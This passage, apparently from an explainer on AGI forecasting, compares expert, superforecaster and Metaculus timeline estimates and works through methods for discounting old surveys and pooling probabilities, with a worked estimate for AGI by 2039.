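| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. That is a modest change of opinion, though the most common answer changed more visibly. The share of matched experts who thought "technology of the century" the likeliest level rose from 38% to 53%. By spring, the superforecasters' most common choice had changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which narrowed the gap between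 the groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

Because the deadline was fixed at 2040, the passing of nine months should have lowered the estimates slightly. New panelists can't explain the rise either. This makes it better evidence of a change of mind than anything in the Metaculus or ESPAI series, though it has limits of its own:

- LEAP started with 399 experts and superforecasters, so about a third of them are missing from the matched group. Those who stayed may be more interested in AI, or more impressed by it, than those who left.
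- About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. With nearly as many large falls as large rises, some of the movement is probably people answering the same question a little differently on another day.
- METR published the Mythos result three days before the second survey closed, so most panelists probably answered without it.

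The repeated question in the institute's article *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* was about impact, not dates. The panel gave its AGI date of 2050 only in the second survey, so we can't yet tell from LEAP whether that date is moving.

### Who moved first, and whether the crowd overshot

Metaculus forecasters shortened their timelines before the researchers did. By October 2022 Metaculus's strong median had fallen to 2040, while ESPAI's respondents, who had answered that summer, still put HLMI about where researchers had put it in 2016. Over the following 14 months the researchers' HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, about as far as the Metaculus date moved over a similar period. It moved another five years earlier by December 2024, when Metaculus was changing little. The gap between the strong Metaculus date and HLMI shrank from about 20 years in 2022 to about ten in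 2024.

Some of this lead comes from how the forecasts are collected. A Metaculus user can update a forecast the day a model comes out, while ESPAI can only pick up a change when AI Impacts runs another round. The summer 2022 round also sampled researchers from two venues, so it may have missed others who had already changed their minds.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, collected the AGI dates of well-known forecasters and found a similar pattern. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 many moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of AI 2027, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. Some of the delays announced in 2025 presumably reflected only the passing of another year, as on Metaculus.

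Until the AGI questions resolve, we can test only indirectly whether the fast revisions were right. A source that uses its information well should not revise in a predictable direction. If someone gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance today and expects to say 40% next year, she has reason to say 40% now. Revisions that keep going the same way therefore suggest underreaction, and revisions that reverse suggest overreaction.

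By this test ESPAI's respondents look slow to revise, because their HLMI date has moved earlier in every round. The weak Metaculus median looks like an overreaction. In spring 2023 it was January 2026, which passed without any system qualifying. That miss alone is weak evidence, since the crowd had given even odds that AGI would come later, but the crowd has since moved its median two and a half years later. The strong median looks best, because it has stayed between about 2031 and 2033 since spring 2023, through o3 and Mythos. The test is rough, because real news can also point the same way several times in a row, and since 2022 it has seldom pointed towards slower AI.

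Short-range results support the people who revised quickly. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026 and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, and that experts had done better but had still underestimated it. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Someone who assumed that whatever the leaders predicted for six months' time would take six to 18 months would have done well.

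Todd revised his own forecasts in the right direction, but too little. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. As a LEAP panelist from August 2025, he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also wrongly thought that a rise from 2% to 4% was a small step, but on a steady trend it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

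None of this shows that forecast AGI dates should change as fast as benchmark forecasts, since benchmark forecasts are little help in estimating how much improvement AGI needs. In its analysis of the 2025 forecasts, Epoch AI argued that forecasters as a group shouldn't update much after overshooting.

### A rule for discounting old surveys

A more recent survey can't replace ESPAI if it uses an easier definition and a looser group of respondents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports a survey of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Some 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Taken literally, these answers put the median only a few years away. With 103 answers, each percentage could be off by about ten points through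 chance alone, but the median would still be within roughly five years. The definition and the sample are bigger problems than sampling error. The survey defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is a far lower bar than HLMI. Its respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI, which makes them a much looser group than ESPAI's.

For surveys that do ask the right question, the discount can depend on how much the group's opinion wanders. Suppose a fresh survey is typically wrong by $\sigma$ years, and the group's date typically moves by $d$ years in a year. If those two errors are unrelated, a survey that is $t$ years old has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + d^2 t$. Weighting by the inverse of the squared error, and giving a fresh survey a weight of 1, leaves an old one with

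$$w = \frac{1}{1 + t/h}, \qquad h = \frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where $h$ is the age at which the survey has lost half its weight.

ESPAI's history gives a range for $d$. Its HLMI date moved by 1, 13 and 5 years over about eight and a half years. The squares of these moves sum to 195, or about 23 per year, so $d$ is a little under 5. Using only the two moves since 2022 gives a $d$ of about 9. Nobody knows $\sigma$, but the 17-year gap between the answers to questions asking for years and questions asking for probabilities suggests it is at least 8 or 9. With $\sigma$ set to 10, the half-weight age is between 1.2 and 4.4 years, and two years is a reasonable working figure.

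| Source | Age in October 2026 | Weight if $h$ is 2 years | Weight if $h$ is 1.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, AGI question | 5 months | 83% | 74% |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | 1.8 years | 52% | 40% |
| ESPAI, October 2023 | 3 years | 40% | 29% |
| XPT, October 2022 | 4 years | 33% | 23% |

A forecast's age runs from the day people answered, not from publication. The shorter half-weight age applies if the survey came before a period of rapid revision, as the XPT did, or if events have already overtaken the survey's own near-term answers, as may have happened with the ESPAI round that gave 2054. A newer round of the same survey replaces the older one, since the two are successive readings of one source. The October 2023 row is there only for readers who find 2047 quoted in a recent article.

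The discount lowers a survey's weight without changing its date, so ESPAI's HLMI date should stay at 2042, with about half the weight of a fresh survey. ESPAI's last five-year drop took 14 months, and at that rate its date would be about 2034 by now. The date should move that far only if a source that has repeated its question shows a similar change. The strong Metaculus median, which reflects news since December 2024, is no earlier than it was then, and LEAP's matched panel moved only a little.

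## Combine the forecasts

Most of the work in combining forecasts comes before any formula. If two sources answered different questions, or one of the figures is three years old, no pooling rule can repair that afterwards. A sensible order is:

1. **Fix the event and the year.** Write down one event and one date, such as "AGI by the end of 2039". A probability by a fixed year is easier to combine than a median date, because it can include the chance that AGI never comes.
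2. **Drop or discount old figures.** Drop a survey round if the same survey has a newer one, and lower the weight of anything else in line with its age.
3. **Convert every figure to an unconditional probability** of the event by that year.
4. **Judge the overlap.** Decide which sources share people, data or question wording.
5. **Set the weights**, and write down the reasons before calculating what they do to the answer.
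6. **Pool**, and run a second rule as a check.
7. **Report a range**, and name the assumption behind each end of it.

### Three pooling rules

Suppose $k$ sources give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$ for the same event, with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ that add up to 1. The simplest rule is the weighted average:

$$p = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, p_i$$

The median is the middle probability when the probabilities are sorted from lowest to highest. With unequal weights, it is the first probability in that order at which the running total of the weights reaches half their sum.

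The geometric mean of odds works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It multiplies the sources' odds together, each raised to the power of its weight:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

For example, forecasts of 10% and 50% are odds of 1/9 and 1. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of 1/9 × 1, or 1/3, which is a probability of 25%. The plain average is 30%.

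All three rules combine probabilities, not dates. Some very late answers can distort an average of dates. Among respondents to ESPAI's 2023 round who named years, the median answer for a 10% chance of full automation of labor was 40 years away, but the mean was about 508,000 years. The median avoids this problem. It also gives the same curve whether one pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability, which is the main reason Adamczewski chose it for the survey.

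The average and the geometric mean of odds nearly agree when the forecasts lie between about 20% and 80%. They differ most when one forecast is close to 0% or 100%. (With two forecasts, the median is the same as the average.)

| Two forecasts, equally weighted | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
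| XPT medians for extinction from AI by 2100: 0.38% and 3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Final medians in the adversarial collaboration: 0.12% and 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |

In the second and third rows, which are Adamczewski's example, one forecaster becomes ten times more confident that the event won't happen, and the average hardly moves. In the last row, the choice of rule changes the answer sixfold, more than any plausible choice of weights would change a date forecast.

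The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very small probabilities, so it suits forecasters who can tell 0.1% from 1%. If one person enters "0%" to mean "very unlikely", the pooled answer becomes zero. Adamczewski couldn't use this method on ESPAI's individual answers because, for nearly every year, many of the fitted curves were practically at 0 or 1.

One fix is to replace extreme answers with less extreme ones, for example by counting everything below 1% as 1%. The result depends heavily on the cutoff. Adamczewski found that the plain average of ESPAI's answers roughly matches the geometric mean with cutoffs at 10% and 90%. He thinks these cutoffs are extreme, since the survey itself asked for the years in which the chance would be 10% and 90%.

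Epoch AI used both rules in its 2023 review of AGI forecasts. It combined forecasts from explicit models with a weighted average, because each model rests on its own assumptions. Each weight is the chance that a model's assumptions are right, so the overall probability is the sum of each model's answer times its weight. For people's judgments it used the geometric mean of odds, because each person has already taken everything they know into account.

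The review found that the pooled dates from models were sensitive to the weights and even more to the pooling method, but judgment-based forecasts were less sensitive because they were closer together. Atkinson, who was updating the review, fitted curves to the Samotsvety team's individual forecasts, pooled the curves, and got results close to the team's own.

### Pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%

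An average of several forecasts can be too close to 50%. Suppose three people start at 50% on a question, and each finds a piece of evidence, unrelated to the others, that moves her to 70%. Someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds, $(7/3)^3 \approx 12.7$, and reach 93%, but the average of the three forecasts is still 70%. To correct for this, forecasters can push the average further from 50%, which is called extremizing.

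A general version needs the odds everyone would have given before seeing the evidence, $O_0$, and the pooled odds from the geometric mean, $O$:

$$O' = O_0 \left(\frac{O}{O_0}\right)^{a}$$

If the three people's evidence is completely separate, $a$ is 3. If they all read the same report, $a$ is 1 and the combined forecast stays at 70%, because they share one piece of evidence. Between these extremes, $a$ equals the effective number of sources if the evidence behaves like measurements with normally distributed errors. With an average correlation of 0.6, three sources count as about 1.4, and the combined forecast is 76%. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 71%.

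There is some evidence that pushing a combined forecast away from 50% can help. The old Metaculus prediction included such a push and beat the ordinary community prediction on yes-or-no AI questions. But it combined forecasts from individuals, many of whom knew different things. Metaculus, LEAP and ESPAI each already pool hundreds of people and share much of their information, so a push may help less when combining the three.

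A further problem for AGI is that extremizing pushes the pooled forecast away from the starting point $O_0$. This is 50% only if everyone began undecided, and nobody knows what an uninformed person should think about AGI by 2039. The worked example below gives a pooled probability of about 48%. If the sources began at 50% and are treated as independent, extremizing lowers this to 43%. If they began at 10% and are still treated as independent, it raises the probability to 98%, which is far above any of the three forecasts. With a 10% start and a correlation of 0.6, the result is 66%. Extremizing is better left out because the result depends so heavily on these assumptions.

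### A worked example: AGI by the end of 2039

This example uses 2039 because LEAP published a figure for that year. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the chance is 20%.

Metaculus publishes three points on its curve for the strong AGI question: the median and the two quartiles. In a copy of its question list marked 26 October 2026, the median is 8 November 2030 and the quartiles are 26 March 2028 and October 2036. The median was October 2032 in July, almost two years later, so it is best to use the figure on the live page on the day of pooling.

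The curve therefore passes 75% about three years before the end of 2039. The remaining probability halved, from 50% to 25%, in just under six years. If it kept halving at that rate, the chance by the end of 2039 would be 83%. The curve's actual value is probably lower, because these curves flatten out. An older copy of the question's page, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020), left 1.7% of the probability beyond 2199, where constant halving would leave almost none. A fair estimate for the end of 2039 is 80%.

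The ESPAI figure requires the most guesswork because Portfolio gives only one point on the December 2024 curve for HLMI, a 50% chance by 2042. The 2023 curve reached 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047. Moving that whole curve five years earlier gives 44% by 2039, and compressing it in proportion to the shorter wait gives a little under 43%. The example uses 43%, though the 2024 round's full curve would be better if available. The figure is also slightly too high because it assumes that science continues undisrupted, and the survey gives no probability of that with which to correct it.

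| Source | Event | Chance by the end of 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms professionals at non-physical work | 20% |
| ESPAI | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 43% |
| Metaculus | One system passes four tests, including building a model car | 80% |

With equal weights, the average and the geometric mean of odds are both 48%, and the median is 43%. The first two agree because 20% and 80% are equally far below and above 50%, so they cancel out under either method.

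Weights can then change for three reasons.

**Age.** If a forecast loses half its weight in two years, LEAP keeps 83% and ESPAI 52%, while Metaculus keeps all of it.

**Overlap.** LEAP and ESPAI both recruit published AI researchers, so they probably share more errors with each other than with Metaculus. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the pair counts as 1.25 independent sources, and each gets a weight of 0.625 against 1 for Metaculus. This weighting favors Metaculus because it assumes the platform's errors are unrelated to the experts'. If all three sources were equally correlated, equal weights would still be right, and overlap would only widen the range.

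**Track record.** On the XPT's resolved AI questions, experts did better than superforecasters, by a likelihood ratio of between 3 and 9. But LEAP, the only source combined here that reports both kinds of forecaster, had different participants. If its superforecasters' answers had the same spread as its experts' but were shifted three years earlier, the superforecasters gave AGI by 2039 about a 25% chance. Weighting LEAP's experts three to one over its superforecasters lowers the pooled forecast only slightly, from 23% with equal weights to 21%.

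Applying the ratio to all three sources requires deciding which of them should get credit for the XPT experts' better results. LEAP and ESPAI could get it because they also ask experts. Alternatively, Metaculus could get it because its forecasters expect faster progress, and the XPT's experts did better by expecting more from AI. The table shows both options with a ratio of 3, then with a weaker ratio of 1.35, which assumes only a 30% chance that the benchmark and Olympiad results are relevant to AGI.

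| Weights (LEAP, ESPAI, Metaculus) | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (1, 1, 1) | 48% | 48% | 43% |
| Reduced for age (0.83, 0.52, 1) | 51% | 51% | 43% |
| Reduced for overlap (0.625, 0.625, 1) | 53% | 54% | 43% |
| Reduced for age and overlap (0.52, 0.33, 1) | 57% | 58% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio of 3 for the expert sources (3, 3, 1) | 38% | 37% | 43% |
| Likelihood ratio of 3 for the faster forecast (1, 1, 3) | 61% | 62% | 80% |
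| Ratio of 1.35 for the expert sources (1.35, 1.35, 1) | 45% | 44% | 43% |
| Ratio of 1.35 for the faster forecast (1, 1, 1.35) | 51% | 52% | 43% |

The choice between the average and the geometric mean matters least, changing the result by about one percentage point. The median is a bad choice with only three sources, because it either stays at 43% or jumps to 80% when one source gets just over half the weight.

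The likelihood ratio changes the combined forecast most, from 38% to 61% depending only on which group gets the credit, which is a good reason not to use it at full strength here. With the weaker ratio, the two readings differ by six percentage points, about as much as this evidence can justify.

All of these rows come down to how much weight Metaculus gets. If LEAP and ESPAI share the rest equally and Metaculus has a share $w$ of the total, the average is

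$$31.5\% + 48.5\% \times w$$

so every ten points of weight that go to Metaculus add about five points to the answer. Leaving Metaculus out altogether gives 32%, and leaving out LEAP instead gives 62%. Anyone who wants to argue about the pooled number should argue about how much weight Metaculus deserves.

### Where the definitions make pooling improper

A more basic fault is that the 48% averages the probabilities of three different events, so it isn't the probability of any of them. Whether it is too high or too low depends on which event the reader cares about.

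HLMI nearly implies the other two milestones, so consistent Metaculus forecasters must give it a probability of no more than about 80% by 2039. LEAP's experts must give it no more than about 20%, or a little higher because their panel might be slow to agree. The equal-weight 48% is therefore close to an upper limit for HLMI. It is neither an upper nor a lower limit for the Metaculus tests, because LEAP's experts could think that a system will pass four tests long before it can replace most professionals.

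Sarma and colleagues point out that platforms in general need concrete criteria to resolve a question. Such criteria narrow what AI has to do and are easier to meet, so platform dates will probably be earlier than survey dates even if everyone agrees about AI.

A better method is to translate each forecast to the reader's event before pooling. Suppose the event is LEAP's AGI, which is closest to what employers and governments usually mean. Write $A$ for the Metaculus milestone by 2039 and $B$ for LEAP's AGI by 2039. Then

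$$P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A) + P(B \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Metaculus puts $P(A)$ at 80%. The reader has to supply the other two probabilities, and the table uses invented values for them. If no system has passed the Metaculus tests, the table assumes a 10% chance that LEAP's AGI arrives anyway, perhaps because of the model car test. If a system has passed them, the table uses three different values for the chance that LEAP's AGI arrives by the same date.

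| Chance of LEAP's AGI by 2039 if a system passes the Metaculus tests by then | Metaculus's 80%, translated | Equal-weight average of the three sources |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26% | 30% |
| 50% | 42% | 35% |
| 80% | 66% | 43% |

The translation lowers the pooled forecast from 48% to between 30% and 43%, as large an effect as most of the changes in weights. The size of the drop depends on how likely it is that, if one system could hold a two-hour conversation, pass the exams, write the programs and build the car, AI would also be outperforming good lawyers and accountants by 2039. LEAP's experts would probably choose a low probability, because they think a benchmark result is far from doing whole jobs.

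The example uses ESPAI's 43% without adjustment. HLMI is harder to achieve than the capability in LEAP's question, but LEAP's question also requires a product and a vote, which take time. Nothing published shows how large either effect is, so the example assumes they cancel out.

A reader could then report a probability of about 35% for AGI, as LEAP defines it, by the end of 2039, with a range from 20% to 50%. The low end is LEAP's forecast, the only one of the three made for exactly this question. The high end comes from using the most generous translation in the table and giving Metaculus double weight, which gives 49%. The range shows how much reasonable choices can change the estimate, but it isn't a confidence interval, because all three sources could be wrong in the same direction.

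### Four positions on weighting

80,000 Hours reviews forecasts from five groups (company leaders, published researchers, Metaculus, the XPT's superforecasters and Samotsvety), lists the faults of each and gives some weight to all of them, without calculating a pooled number. It concludes that experts see AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility, although many expect it much later. The author compares this to an airplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't, where nobody would treat the disagreement as a reason to board.

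This approach avoids false precision and handles differences in definition better than an average does. The best objection is that nobody can check a discount of unstated size. "A realistic possibility" could equally mean a 10% chance or a 50% chance, and these would justify very different amounts of preparation. The airplane comparison works only because boarding is optional and waiting does little harm. A government deciding how much to spend on preparing for AGI by 2030 needs at least a rough number.

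Epoch AI did put numbers on credibility. Eight staff members each judged how likely it was that a forecaster or group was well calibrated on AGI, and the review averaged their weights for the judgment-based forecasts:

| Forecast | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight from one person | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2022 | 0.08 | 0.01 and 0.18 | 40% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 0.23 | 0.14 and 0.40 | 63% |
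| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24 and 0.55 | 60% |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 0.05 and 0.47 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy | 0.12 | 0.02 and 0.25 | 44% |
| Pooled | | | 57% |

It helps that readers can see these weights and replace them, but nobody can test them because no AGI forecast has resolved. The review attributes the high weights for Samotsvety and Metaculus partly to the staff's familiarity with them and trust in their forecasting. That trust may be justified, but it reflects the views of eight people at one organisation.

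The weights also made little difference. Pooling the same five forecasts with equal weights gives 54% by 2050 instead of 57%. Weights would matter more today, because the sources are further apart for 2039 than these five were for 2050. Epoch AI gave Metaculus almost three times the weight of ESPAI. Using that ratio in the worked example, and giving LEAP the same weight as ESPAI, would raise the result from 48% with equal weights to 60%.

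Overlap between the forecasts is also a weakness. Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of a model that the review counted separately, and staff who trusted the model tended to trust her forecast. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence* wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were, and assumed that the Metaculus figure already took the others into account.

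Sarma and colleagues advise against optimizing around any single estimate. They want planners to use forecasts the way defense planners use scenarios. A planner can prepare for a war over Taiwan without settling its probability, because the war is plausible and would be serious. They also recommend deciding in advance which observations should trigger a change of plan, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or AI automating more than half of AI research. And they want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a different investment policy, because a decision-maker can't tell what to do from a probability of 20% alone.

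Triggers work even if the pooled probability is wrong, so they are useful whatever weights a reader prefers. But the scenario approach still requires probabilities. Planners have to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to plan for, and how to divide a limited budget between AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2055. A planner who gives both scenarios the same staff and money has in effect given them equal weight, without having to defend it. A rough pooled probability with a wide range makes the weighting explicit.

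Skeptics argue that no group has shown any skill at forecasting a new technology decades ahead, so combining their forecasts still produces only a guess, however they are weighted. This view has a good deal of support. Sarma and colleagues note that AI experts necessarily lack a track record on AGI itself. They also cite an analysis of past predictions, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction. ESPAI's last two HLMI dates, 24 and 18 years ahead, fit that pattern, but its 2016 date, 45 years ahead, doesn't.

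If nobody can forecast AGI, as skeptics argue, then nobody can rule out 2030 either, and anyone who ignores the forecasts and carries on as usual is acting on their own forecast that AGI is far off. Forecasts are also somewhat informative at shorter range. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the XPT, the experts had given the four AI outcomes more than twice the probability that the superforecasters had, so some people did foresee progress better than others, at least two or three years ahead.

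Skeptics are right that accuracy on short-run questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AGI, because accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions had no clear link to participants' views on long-run risk. This is a reason to give the forecasts nearly equal weights and report a wide range, but not to leave them out.

Of the four methods, a mixture of Epoch AI's and RAND's seems the most defensible. It would use explicit weights that stay close to equal, give a range showing how the result changes with the weights, and set triggers for revising the plan. 80,000 Hours' list of faults is a good source of reasons for the weights.

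### Common errors and how they show

Most mistakes in pooling move the answer by a few points, so a reader who sees only the final number can't spot them. The table repeats the worked example with one mistake at a time. The correct calculation with equal weights and no translation gives 48%.

| Error | What goes into the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Using LEAP's conditional figure | 25% instead of 20% | 49% |
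| Using ESPAI's 2023 round | 35% instead of 43% | 45% |
| Using Metaculus's curve from October 2025 | About 64% instead of 80% | 42% |
| Using ESPAI's occupation question (FAOL) instead of HLMI | About 13% instead of 43% | 38% |
| Using Metaculus's weak question | About 90% instead of 80% | 51% |
| Counting Metaculus again through an article that quotes it | A second 80% | 56% |
| Using the geometric mean of odds when one source says 0% | 0% instead of 20% | 0% |
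| Treating the sources as independent and pushing away from a 10% starting point | Three times the evidence | 98% |

The 13% for FAOL is a rough estimate. It is based on a 10% chance by 2037 in the journal article on ESPAI's 2023 round and a 20% chance by 2051 in Adamczewski, and it allows for the earlier median in the 2024 round. Whether HLMI is the right choice over FAOL or just the customary one is also debatable. If the two questions describe one event, as Adamczewski holds, the average of 43% and 13% belongs in the pool, which makes the pooled forecast 43%.

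Some of these errors are larger for later years. Forgetting to convert LEAP's figure raises the pooled forecast by only one point for 2039, but by five points for 2065, because 75% goes into the pool instead of 60%. Other errors can offset each other, so a reader who uses both the 2023 survey and the weak Metaculus question gets 48%, the same as the correct calculation, even though two of the three inputs are wrong.

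The easiest check is to publish the inputs next to the result, each with its event, the date people answered and the conversion applied. A missing date usually means someone copied the figure from an article, and a missing event usually means the pool mixes definitions. It also helps to recalculate with each source removed in turn. In the worked example, this changes the answer from 48% to 32%, 50% or 62%, and anyone quoting the 48% should include those figures.
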